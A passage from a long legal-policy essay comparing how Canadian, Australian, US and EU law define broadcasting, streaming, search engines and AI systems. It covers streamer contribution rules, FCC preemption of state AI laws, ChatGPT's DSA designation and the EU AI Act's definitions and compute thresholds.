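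On 21 May 2026, the CRTC's *The Path Forward* (2026) raised the streamers' requirement to 15%, including the earlier 5%, and lowered the requirement for private Canadian broadcasters from between 30% and 45% to 25%. The CRTC wanted contributions to be equitable, "though not necessarily equal". Canadian groups below C$25 million would no longer have a spending requirement of this kind.

| Canadian broadcasting revenue per year | What a streaming service would have to do |
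|---|---|
| Under C$10 million | No registration |
| C$10 million or more | Register |
| C$25 million or more | Spend 15% of that revenue on Canadian programming, with freedom over how to divide it |
| C$100 million or more | Spend the 15% partly on French-language and minority-language programmes, partnerships with Canadian rights holders and a fund for services of exceptional importance |

Revenue fits this purpose well. The duty is to pay a share of income, so a company's Canadian income indicates fairly directly how much it can contribute, whichever network or format it uses. It would be a worse proxy for whether a service shows children violent films, because a small company can do that too. (Several US laws on frontier AI developers also use revenue lines, for duties that concern safety.)

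The CRTC can also change these lines easily, because it set them in its own decisions rather than in the Act. This flexibility proved a limited advantage, since the whole payment scheme also depended on CRTC decisions and politicians turned against it within two weeks.

### The government's reversal in 2026

On 3 June the government told the CRTC to back down and promised C$600 million in public money instead. *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that the Motion Picture Association, which represents the large American streamers, and the US ambassador had both objected to the policy. Canada was trying to renew its trade agreement with the United States. When asked whether the decision was another concession, Prime Minister Mark Carney said the government was looking at what the policy would cost Canadians.

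It was unclear at first whether the original 5% would survive. Amazon, Apple, Spotify and the Motion Picture Association's Canadian branch had challenged it in the Federal Court of Appeal, and a stay had suspended the payments since December 2024. In late June 2026 the court asked the government about its plans, since a repeal could make the case pointless. The government replied on 17 July that it meant "to eliminate the base contribution requirement on streaming services" (quoted in Geist, 2026, *Starting Over*).

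The US Trade Representative said that Canada would not "really get credit" for the concession (Karadeglija 2026, *Ottawa to ‘eliminate’ streamers’ CanCon payments, provide government funding instead*). The trade talks collapsed in August, and the funds then received no new money by the annual deadline of 31 August (Legree 2026, *Streamers refuse to make scheduled ‘Cancon’ payments under Online Streaming Act*). Several companies had paid the year before even though the stay excused them. In September, the government still planned to remove the requirement despite the end of the talks (Legree 2026, *‘Nothing further to report’*).

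The November budget provided the C$600 million, but only for one fiscal year. *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy* (Geist, 2026) shows that the government divided much of it according to the CRTC's 2024 plan, but in far larger amounts. The Canada Media Fund, for example, gets C$213.4 million in public money, in place of the roughly C$56 million that streamers would have paid.

Ministers have since given different signals about future streamer payments. Culture minister Marc Miller insisted on 9 November that streamers would eventually have to pay their fair share, but *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay* (Van Dyk, 2026) reported that he would not say when. A day later Carney said a tax on big technology companies was unnecessary. *Federal government won't clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported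 on 13 November that Carney's office would not say whether this ruled out payments, while a government spokesperson said the CRTC could still impose some.

The government would make the change through a policy direction, an order in which the cabinet gives the CRTC general guidance. As of 10 November, it had still not issued one. It must first consult the CRTC, put a draft before both houses of Parliament and allow at least 30 days for comments. The previous direction on this law took from June to November 2023. Geist, a law professor and long-standing critic of the Act, doubts that a policy direction, which is meant for broad guidance, can cancel one particular decision.

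### What the Canadian dispute was about

Very little of this dispute concerned the definition. Netflix plainly transmits programs over the internet, and changing the word "broadcasting" would not have satisfied an American trade negotiator who objected to the bill. By then, the CRTC, the Supreme Court and Parliament had mostly settled which services were covered. The government says it will not repeal the 2023 Act, so streaming services will probably remain covered even if they pay nothing.

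One trade dispute concerns the promotion of Canadian programmes rather than payments. The Act says that online undertakings should promote these programmes and make them easy to find. Carney said that the United States had pressed Canada to change these rules, and that its demands would have limited Canada's ability to protect its culture, including the French language. The Canadian Press' *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* (2026) reported in August that the regulator would continue with the rules anyway and work out tailored requirements for each streamer.

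Another argument is over the definition of a "Canadian program", which determines what a company can count towards its spending. The CRTC revised this definition in November 2025. Geist lists several related questions that a new scheme would have to settle, such as who owns the rights to a production that a streamer pays for, and whether foreign streamers can draw on the funds they pay into. He thinks it was a mistake to extend the old contribution system to the internet at all.

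The broad definition still mattered because it already counted streaming as broadcasting, so the CRTC could move from exempting streaming services to requiring payments from them without Parliament creating a new regulated category. But the 2023 Act gave the CRTC so much discretion over what each service owed that the cabinet could also try to undo the result without going back to Parliament. A percentage written into the statute would have been harder to reverse, or to correct if it was wrong.

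### Australia takes internet streaming out of the definition

Australia's Broadcasting Services Act of 1992 also defined a broadcasting service broadly, as one that delivered television or radio programs to people with suitable equipment, whether by radio spectrum, cable, optical fibre, satellite or any other means. The Act excluded services that provided only text or data and those that supplied programs on demand from point to point, and it let the communications minister exclude further classes of service.

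The definition therefore excluded on-demand video from the start, but it was unclear whether it also excluded live streaming. A company that streamed a channel might have needed a television licence, and Parliament had barred new commercial television licences until the end of 2006. In September 2000 the minister, Richard Alston, determined that a service providing television or radio programs over the internet was not a broadcasting service unless it used the broadcasting services bands, the frequencies set aside for broadcasters.

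Australia's approach gave internet companies more certainty than the Canadian exemption did. The CRTC could add conditions to an exempt Canadian service later, because the service was still a broadcaster. Australian streaming services were not classed as broadcasters, so the broadcasting regulator could not impose conditions on them until the minister or Parliament acted.

The determination is also technology-specific, and it affected copyright, which was far from its original purpose. Australia's Copyright Act borrowed the term "broadcasting service" from the 1992 Act. Radio stations had a licence from the record companies' collecting society to broadcast recordings, and many simultaneously streamed their programmes online. In 2013 the Full Court of the Federal Court held that the online stream was not a broadcast, so the licence did not cover it and stations needed separate permission to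 stream the same songs.

### The Convergence Review's "content service enterprises"

In 2011 the Australian government asked a committee under Glen Boreham, a former head of IBM Australia, to review media regulation as a whole. The Convergence Review's final report, published in April 2012, proposed to stop sorting companies by how they delivered content. It would have regulated "content service enterprises", which had to meet three conditions:

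- They controlled the professional content that they delivered.
- They had a large number of Australian users for that content.
- They earned a high level of revenue in Australia from supplying it.

The review suggested initial thresholds of 500,000 users a month and A$50 million a year in revenue from professional content, which a regulator would adjust over time. A qualifying company could have had duties on media ownership, content standards and support for Australian programmes, whether it had begun as a newspaper, a television network or a website.

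This definition was entity-based, with a functional element. The control condition served roughly the same purpose as editorial responsibility in EU law, and the word "professional" excluded ordinary users' videos. The two size conditions excluded bloggers and small start-ups, so the drafters did not need a long list of exclusions like the one in Canada's later Act.

The review estimated that about 15 companies would qualify at first, nearly all of them established media groups. That could be a sign of a good test, since those companies did have the most influence on Australians in 2012. But newspapers would have come under the same rules as broadcasters, while large internet companies would have stayed outside them until their revenue from professional content grew. Revenue and user numbers lag behind influence, so a company that spends its early years attracting an audience may have a great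 deal of influence before it has A$50 million in sales.

The Labor government did not adopt the new category, so its user and revenue thresholds were never tested in practice. In March 2013 the government introduced a narrower set of six media bills, which included a public interest test for large media mergers and oversight of the bodies that handle complaints about the press. Newspaper publishers campaigned fiercely against them. Parliament passed two of the bills, and the government withdrew the other four. Those four failed because of objections about press freedom and the speed with which the government tried to pass them, so their defeat provides little evidence for or against using such thresholds to define a media company.

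### The streaming investment law of 2025

Australia returned to a size test in November 2025, when Parliament passed a local content law for streaming services. It applies to subscription video-on-demand services with a million or more Australian subscribers. These services must spend either 10% of their programme expenditure for Australia or 7.5% of their Australian revenue on new Australian drama, children's, documentary, arts and educational programmes.

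The law covers much less than the Convergence Review proposed. It defines one kind of service by its function, sets one numerical threshold, and imposes a single duty. It does not cover YouTube's free service, because viewers do not subscribe to it, or the television networks' free streaming apps. The drafters knew both products well, so neither omission results from outdated wording, as the US Audio Home Recording Act's failure to cover internet copying did.

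A company can easily check its subscriber count, which rarely changes much from month to month. But a service with 990,000 subscribers has no duty to invest, then takes on the full duty once it crosses the threshold, whereas Canada's revenue tiers added obligations in steps. The threshold is also the same for cheap and expensive services, although the amount each must spend depends on its own expenditure or revenue.

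The government had intended to have such a requirement in place by mid-2024 but missed that date, partly because of concern about Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, which limits how far Australia can favour its own producers. The subscriber test applies equally to foreign and domestic companies, and the Australian service Stan has enough subscribers to be covered alongside Netflix. That makes it harder to call the law a charge on American companies, but Canada's experience suggests that the US government may object to the payments even if the definition is neutral.

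## Attempts to fit AI services into communications law

Most of the definitions in communications law predate AI chatbots, but regulators have started applying them to AI services. The US FCC has asked whether a law about competition in telephone service lets it preempt, or override, state laws on AI. The European Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine.

### One sentence in an inquiry about cables

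The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that the FCC evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with the agency's work under the Communications Act. This was odd because the FCC had never claimed authority over AI. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* suggests that the administration chose the FCC because no other federal agency had both the power to preempt state laws and jurisdiction over an even loosely related field.

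That September, FCC chair Brendan Carr said the agency could act under Section 253, which bans state and local barriers to telecommunications services. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) quotes him as saying that states and cities might be regulating "a portion of AI services" too heavily. Gateway Fiber later invoked Section 253 against Minnesota cities.

On 30 September the FCC opened an inquiry into state and local obstacles to building cable networks. The inquiry was mostly about permits and fees, but in one sentence the FCC asked whether it should consider if laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" effectively prohibit telecommunications services over cables. It also said it could declare a whole category of state laws inconsistent with Section 253 without examining them one by one.

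The FCC also raised AI in a parallel notice on wireless networks. HWG LLP's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025), a law firm newsletter, reports that the FCC asked the public to "provide legal theories" on how it could preempt state and local AI rules. This suggests that the agency did not yet have a settled theory of its own.

FCC Commissioner Anna M. Gomez supported the inquiry into cables but called the agency's authority over AI "dubious at best" (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025). She warned against trying to complete "a failed congressional effort" to stop states from regulating AI.

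### The case for preemption

INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for network companies, urged the FCC to use its powers under Section 253. In passages the states later quoted, it asked the agency to look "beyond physical construction to encompass AI-related restrictions". It listed ways telephone and internet companies use AI, such as detecting spam and fraud, routing calls, answering customers and managing staff. The US Chamber of Commerce also supported the inquiry, in comments by Crenshaw (2025). Its examples included AI that manages network traffic and AI that finds and repairs faults.

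According to this argument, a state that restricts these uses may make a telecommunications service more expensive or even impossible to provide. The argument can apply even if AI is not itself a telecommunications service. For example, a city's fee for digging up a street is not a telecommunications service, but the FCC can override the fee if it effectively keeps a telephone company out of the market.

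The argument is plausible for a law that affects how a network operates. For example, if a state banned software from deciding how to route calls, a telephone company could say the ban stopped it from running a modern network. The argument is much weaker for a state law on using AI to manage staff, which would affect a telephone company no more than it would affect a supermarket.

### The attorneys general: an undefined term and an information service

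Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia replied jointly on 17 December 2025. Two of them were Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026).

The first objection that Arizona, California and other states raised in their *Reply Comments of the States* (2025) was that the FCC had not defined "artificial intelligence". The term could refer to a chatbot, film recommendations, product rankings on a shopping site, or the software in a self-driving car. INCOMPAS, the Chamber and a third supporter, Connect AI, had not defined it either. The states argued that they could not respond properly to a proposal whose scope nobody had stated.

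The vague definition left states unsure which of their own laws the FCC might override, whereas vagueness usually leaves companies unsure of their duties. The attorneys general gave the example of a state court disciplining a lawyer for filing a brief with case citations invented by AI. The example is somewhat unfair, since the FCC had asked only about laws that effectively prohibit telecommunications services, but it shows how much the phrase "govern or limit uses of AI" could cover.

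States have the same difficulty when they write their own AI laws. The filing quotes Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who wrote that it "can prove challenging" to distinguish AI from algorithms or from software in general. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in December 2026 that states could define AI products differently. He wanted one national standard.

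The attorneys general also argued that AI is "a classic information service". A chatbot fits the 1996 definition well, because it generates, transforms and retrieves information. It is not telecommunications, because it answers a question with new text instead of carrying the user's words unchanged.

The FCC has no general authority to regulate information services, so it cannot preempt state laws on them, just as it cannot preempt state net neutrality rules. The attorneys general also quoted the Sixth Circuit's 2025 broadband ruling, in which the court said "everyone agrees" that companies providing content and services over the internet, such as Netflix, Amazon and Google, offer information services.

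This is a strong argument against any claim that the FCC can regulate chatbots directly. It does not fully address the arguments of INCOMPAS and the Chamber, whose examples concern telephone and internet companies that use AI. For those cases, the attorneys general relied on the effect a state law must have before Section 253 applies. In 1997 the FCC said the law must "materially inhibit or limit" a company's ability to compete. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in 2008 that the mere possibility of such an effect is not enough.

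The attorneys general pointed out that the FCC had not tried to show such an effect. They listed state laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, on setting rents with AI and on telling consumers when they are dealing with a machine. None of these laws seems able to keep a telephone company out of a market. The attorneys general also argued that Congress would have to speak much more clearly before an agency could displace so much state law. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and two allied organisations likewise told the FCC that Congress had given it no such jurisdiction.

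### Broadband's classification makes the FCC's claim weaker

Public Knowledge had made a related argument before the FCC voted to open the inquiry. It objected to Carr's reported description of Section 253 as protecting "modern infrastructure", because the statute protects only telecommunications services. People reach AI services over broadband, and since the Sixth Circuit's ruling broadband has been an information service too. If the court had upheld the 2024 classification, Carr could have argued that a state AI law interfered with the telecommunications service that carries AI to its users. He can no longer argue that, so AI is, in Public Knowledge's words, "one step further removed" from anything Section 253 protects.

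The FCC has "ancillary" authority to act on matters related to the services Congress told it to regulate, when it needs to do so to carry out a duty Congress gave it. Public Knowledge says that the FCC used this authority to preempt state regulation of internet telephony, a service it had never classified. But when the FCC tried to require copying controls in television equipment, the D.C. Circuit held that ancillary authority does not extend to what happens before or after a transmission. The same limit would probably apply to AI models, because a model produces its answer before anyone transmits it.

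Another provision requires the FCC to act if broadband is not reaching all Americans quickly enough. In 2018 the agency decided that this provision was only a statement of policy and gave the FCC no powers. The FCC could reverse that decision, but after *Loper Bright* judges would decide for themselves whether the new reading was right. Even if the FCC won, it would have to explain how a state's AI law slows broadband construction.

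Public Knowledge goes further and doubts that AI is an information service. It argues that an information service must reach people "via telecommunications", whereas AI reaches them via broadband, which is now an information service. This goes too far, because a broadband company still transmits data, which is telecommunications under the 1996 Act, even though it does not legally sell transmission as a separate service. The Sixth Circuit ruling that classified broadband as an information service also treated websites as information services. The disagreement makes little difference to preemption, because the FCC lacks general authority over AI on either view.

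Public Knowledge also says that AI does not involve a telecommunications service "anywhere", but some telephone companies use AI to route calls. A state law that barred this use would still be the strongest case for preemption under Section 253.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025, six days before the attorneys general filed their reply. The order (Federal Register, 2025) gives the FCC a different task from its inquiry. The chair must open a proceeding to decide whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

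The order gives the FCC chair 90 days to open the proceeding, starting when the Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish that list. It also had to make states with listed laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme, as far as the law allows. A state could therefore lose broadband money because of how it regulates AI, even if the FCC never preempted its law.

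The order does not define "AI models" or "State AI laws". It also names no statute authorizing the FCC to set a disclosure standard, although it cites one for the related task it gives the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Section 253 would be a poor basis for such a standard because it lets the FCC remove state barriers to telecommunications services, while a disclosure standard would impose federal duties on AI developers.

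After Trump signed the order, Carr said the FCC would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", as quoted by FedScoop. But the Commerce Department missed its deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the department had still not published its list, so the FCC's 90 days had not begun.

The FCC did continue with its inquiry into cables. In June 2026 it proposed rules based on the responses, in FCC's *Build America* (2026). The four main proposals would:

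- presume a violation of Section 253 if a state or city takes more than 120 days over a permit,
- limit permit fees to roughly what managing the streets costs,
- count any free work or equipment that a city demands towards the fee limit, and
- stop cities from adding requirements because a cable also carries other services.

None of these is about AI. The last round of comments closed on 5 November.

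The disclosure proceeding had apparently still not begun by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reviews a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws and mentions no such proceeding. It describes a policy statement that the FTC proposed in July, under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's original AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC says the FTC has no power to preempt state law either. But the FTC's theory rests on a general ban on deceptive business practices, so the agency does not have to show that AI has anything to do with telephone service.

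### ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

European regulators had a definition that came much closer to fitting a chatbot. The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to come under these duties, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

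The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) defines a search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that they argued for classifying ChatGPT as a search engine in 2023, when it was about to gain access to the web. Without that access, it could hardly have met the definition. Similarly, adding messages between offices to Bunker-Ramo's stock-price service in the 1960s threatened to make it a regulated service. OpenAI has reported on ChatGPT under the Act's general rules for search engines since 2024.

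The platform category fits ChatGPT less well. An online platform stores what its users provide and distributes it to the public at their request. Reddit, which the Commission designated as a platform on the same day, does this with every public post. A chatbot's reply, however, normally goes to one person. A public gallery of users' conversations would look more like a platform.

Many of ChatGPT's answers may fit neither category, because the model often writes them without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", a term the FCC used in Computer I. If a user asks about a drug's side effects and ChatGPT looks up the answer online, it is working as a search engine. It is much less clear that it is doing so when it answers from its training, although the user may not notice any difference and could be misled either way.

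The Commission has not settled whether the chat function could be designated separately. A separate designation may not be necessary, because a designated company must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one of these systems. On that reading, designation as a search engine would bring most of the product under the risk rules.

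The user threshold has a similar gap. ChatGPT easily met it with 159.1 million search users in the EU, who are only part of its audience there. An equally popular chatbot that never searched the web might avoid the strict duties, because it would not clearly belong to either category.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. It must assess and reduce risks to children, elections and users' mental health, among other things, and submit to independent audits. It must also give approved researchers access to data and publish a record of the advertisements in ChatGPT. The designation could also matter under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, which lists search engines but not generative AI among the services it covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could eventually come under that law if it meets the law's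 separate tests.

### A film made for one viewer

AI-generated video would test the broadcasting definitions in a similar way. Suppose a service generates a ten-minute comedy about two lighthouse keepers at a subscriber's request and streams it only to that subscriber. The answers below are the author's inferences from the legal texts, not rulings by a regulator or court.

Under the CRTC's 1999 reading of Canadian law, the film is a "program" because it consists of moving images meant to entertain. The service also transmits it, and the CRTC did not require viewers to watch at the same time. The remaining condition is "reception by the public", which the CRTC thought was missing when users significantly customize content. Only one user receives the lighthouse film, so the service is probably not broadcasting.

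The subscriber wrote only one sentence, while the model supplied every image and line of dialogue. If the exception depends on how much the user creates, ordering this film is much like choosing one from a menu. But the CRTC did not count choices that barely changed the viewer's experience, such as camera angles. This suggests that the exception depends on how much the result differs between viewers, and two subscribers with different requests would see entirely different films.

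EU law probably leads to the same result for a different reason. The film could resemble a "programme", which can be any length, but an on-demand service offers programmes from a catalogue, and its provider has editorial responsibility for selecting them. The lighthouse film was not in a catalogue because it did not exist until the subscriber asked for it. The directive is about control over the selection and organisation of programmes, and the company selected none, even though a regulator could object that a company that trains a model and decides what it may depict has more control over the film than a channel that buys finished ones.

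Small changes to the service could alter both answers:

| What the service does | Canada, on the 1999 reading | EU audiovisual directive |
|---|---|---|
| Generates a new film for one subscriber | Probably not broadcasting | Probably not an on-demand service |
| Inserts the subscriber's name into a stock film | Probably broadcasting | Probably an on-demand service |
| Adds a generated film to a menu for all subscribers | Broadcasting | On-demand service, if video is its main purpose |
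| Lets subscribers post generated films to a public feed | Probably broadcasting, though the 2023 Act largely leaves users' uploads alone | Probably a video-sharing platform |

As in *Mediakabel*, the result depends partly on an engineering choice that viewers cannot see. A company would probably have to follow the directive's rules on protecting children if it saved the lighthouse film and offered it to everyone, but probably not if it generated a nearly identical film for each person who asked.

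## The EU AI Act: a neutral definition of AI systems and a compute line for large models

Communications law covers an AI service only if it resembles an older service, such as a search engine or a television channel. The EU wrote its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, specifically for AI, so its drafters had to define AI. They had been negotiating for a year and a half when ChatGPT was released and disrupted their plan. The final Act has one regime for AI systems, which depends mainly on what people use them for, and another for general-purpose AI models, which relies heavily on training compute.

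### The 2021 proposal and its list of techniques

In 2020 the European Commission asked the public how it should regulate AI and received 1,215 contributions. Many comments stressed technology neutrality, but respondents mostly wanted a "narrow, clear and precise definition" of AI. Both requests are hard to satisfy at once because the easiest way to be precise is to name techniques.

The Commission tried to do so in its proposal of April 2021. It promised a definition "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". It then defined an AI system as software that could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people, provided that someone had developed it with a technique listed in an annex. The European Commission's list had three entries:

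- machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written down
- statistical approaches, along with search and optimisation methods

The Commission wanted the list for legal certainty and planned to keep it current through delegated acts, which let the Commission amend parts of an EU law within the powers that law gives it. This was close to the layered drafting that Koops recommended. But the definition as a whole was technology-specific, because it would not have covered software built with an unlisted technique until the Commission added that technique to the list.

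In practice, the list excluded very little. A spreadsheet that computes an average, for example, arguably uses a statistical approach. In comments printed in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland worried that the definition could cover ordinary automated processes.

The definition decided only whether the law applied. The rules for a system depended on its "intended purpose", the use that its provider specifies, as in EU product-safety law. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices and impose strict requirements on high-risk systems. A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, or because its use appeared on a separate list. The same image-recognition software might therefore be high-risk in a medical scanner and almost unregulated in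 a photo album app. This technology-neutral approach survives in the final Act.

### Why general-purpose models did not fit

A large language model can draft a job application, mark an exam or summarise a court file. Its developer does not choose one of these as the model's purpose, so a law that classifies systems by intended purpose has no obvious category for it.

National governments noticed this a year before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing their negotiations, put forward a compromise text. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) stated that general-purpose AI systems had no intended purpose in the legal sense, so selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Duties would have applied only when somebody gave such a system a regulated use. This was consistent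 with the rest of the Act's design, but it would have left the developers of the best-known AI products of the next few years with almost no duties.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position. According to Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, the EU institutions disagreed about general-purpose models until the last minute. Parliament wanted public disclosures about all of them, whatever their risk. The Council preferred a code of conduct because it feared that regulation would hold back young European companies. The Commission proposed tiers that put heavier duties on models with "high impact capabilities". Negotiators settled on a tiered approach in December 2023.

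EU legislators had treated YouTube in much the same way in 2018, when they added a category for video-sharing platforms. Adding a category still leaves difficult cases at the boundary with the old one. Lenhart and colleagues take an example from Boine and Rolnick, in which a teacher uses a language model to evaluate pupils. Under the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. It is unclear whether the school would then need the risk management and documentation expected of a software company. The model's developer knows far more about how the model works than the school does, but cannot predict every use that a teacher, a bank or a hospital will find for it.

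### Industry's case for a narrow definition

The German AI association KI Bundesverband and six similar groups from other European countries complained that "almost any existing and future software" could count as AI under the Commission's proposal. Companies would then have to study a long law to sell ordinary programs. Some critics wanted to limit the Act to machine learning, because people often cannot tell how a machine-learning system reached its result.

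The governments moved partway towards industry's position. To exclude traditional software, Slovenia's text required a system to work out how to reach its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Council's position of December 2022 kept machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches but dropped statistical approaches. Futurium's *Council of EU* attributes this change to a need for clearer criteria to distinguish AI from simpler software. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) praised the Council's work on the definition but still thought the Act would limit the use of AI in Europe.

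Supporters of a broad definition replied that a narrow one would miss systems that threaten people's rights. If a program wrongly refuses someone a loan, it matters little to them whether the program learned from data or followed rules that the bank's staff wrote. The industry groups also noted that a company could carry out some prohibited or high-risk uses without AI, and they wanted the rules to cover measures with an equivalent effect. But such a law would cover even more software than the definition they objected to.

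A company can check whether the Act regulates its software's use before it considers the definition, which weakens the complaint about cost. The duties for high-risk systems will normally not apply to a warehouse's stock-counting program, whether or not it is AI. The definition mainly matters for software whose use the Act regulates. Every company that provides or professionally uses an AI system does have to help its staff understand AI, whatever the system is used for, but legislators softened that duty in 2026.

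### The final definition of an AI system

The final definition has no annex of techniques. Removing the annex also removed the Commission's power to update the definition by delegated act, so only the legislators can now change its wording. The Commission can still publish its interpretation, which it did in July 2025. Its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

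| Element | How the Commission reads it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Any hardware and software, including quantum computers and biological systems that compute | Almost nothing |
| Varying levels of autonomy | The system produces an output that nobody specified exactly, even if a person supplies the input | Fully manual tools |
| Possible adaptiveness | The system may go on learning after release, but need not | Nothing |
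| Explicit or implicit objectives | Developers may code the goals, or people may deduce them from the system's behaviour | Very little |
| Inference | The system works out how to generate outputs, using AI techniques | Traditional software |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, for example | Little, since ordinary software produces some of these too |
| Influence on surroundings | The outputs can affect physical objects or digital spaces | Very little |

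A system does not have to show every element of the definition throughout its life. For example, it may learn from data during development and stay fixed once customers use it.

Inference is the main criterion separating AI from other software. In everyday English, inferring means drawing a conclusion from evidence, which a tax calculator arguably does. The Commission reads the word more technically and looks mainly at how developers built the system. A recital lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that enable inference, and these were two of the three entries in the 2021 annex. Although the definition names no technique, anyone applying it still has to consider which techniques the developers used.

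This makes the definition less technology-neutral than it looks, although the recital's "include" leaves room for techniques that haven't been invented yet. AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision and often use other software, became prominent after the negotiations. In its online answers about the Act, the European Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover them.

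### What the guidelines leave out

The Commission names four groups of software that fall outside the definition:

- **Aids to established optimisation methods.** One example is a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict traffic and divide up bandwidth.
- **Basic data processing.** This includes ordinary spreadsheets and a database search for everyone who bought a product last month.
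- **Classical heuristics.** An example is a chess program that examines possible moves and scores the positions by fixed rules.
- **Simple prediction.** A program that takes last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast belongs here.

It is hard to find a principle that explains all four. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable inference, yet the chess program works by searching. It also counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although they applied rules written by doctors and the recital excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the draft, found no obvious logic behind the examples and traced some of the contradictions to the recital.

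Some of the Commission's reasons for excluding systems are also odd. It suggests that a system may be basic data processing if people have used it for many years, and it excludes some machine-learning systems because a simple statistical rule would perform as well. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, a statement by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that how long a system has been used should be irrelevant. This is a good objection, because if a technique can fall outside the definition by becoming familiar, today's neural networks might eventually do so too, without any change in their effects on people.

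Whether software counts as AI hardly matters in most cases, because the Commission expects the Act to impose no requirements on the "vast majority" of AI systems. It could matter a great deal to a bank that assesses loan applicants by logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the bank may have to meet the high-risk requirements if its system counts as AI. The Commission mentions logistic regression in the passage on optimisation but does not clearly settle whether a system that simply uses it is AI.

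### General-purpose AI models

A model is the trained part of an AI product. An AI system adds other components, such as the interface through which people use it. The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of that part of the Act, treat a model as general-purpose if it meets these conditions:

- It "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.
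- Other companies or the developer can build it into a variety of systems or applications.
- It is not merely in use for research, development or prototyping before its release.

The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data as an example, not a requirement. In this kind of training, a model learns to predict targets taken from the data itself, such as the next word of a text. The definition applies whether the developer offers the model as a download or as an online service. It is based on capability and is largely technology-neutral, but it does not specify how many tasks a model must be able to perform to qualify.

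The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give an indicative criterion that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from text. The Commission singled out language because people and models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

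The figure roughly matches a model with one billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, if the developer trains it on a large amount of data. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. With one billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^23 operations. Ten thousand chips that each did 10^15 operations a second would need less than three hours.

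This low threshold covers many models, but their providers have fairly modest duties. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models have fewer reporting duties unless the models carry systemic risk.

The compute threshold is only a proxy, and the Commission allows exceptions. A model above it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, sharpening images or composing music, and a model below it can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. These cases depend on the statutory wording, but Lenhart and colleagues point out that the Commission did not explain what "competently" means.

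The Commission can revise guidelines more easily than legislators can amend the Act, so it makes sense to keep the number there. But an indicative number gives companies less certainty than a legal threshold, and Lenhart and colleagues expect the revisions always to be slightly behind the newest models, partly because leading companies do much of their research in private.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

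Companies often adapt other developers' models, for example by training a general language model further on legal documents. The Commission had to decide when the adapting company itself becomes a provider of a general-purpose model. The general test is whether the modification significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog. The Commission generally presumes a significant effect if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

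Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^24 operations. A company that uses 10^24 to adapt it would be below the line, while one that uses 3 × 10^24 would be above it. If the adapting company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the line is instead a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields.

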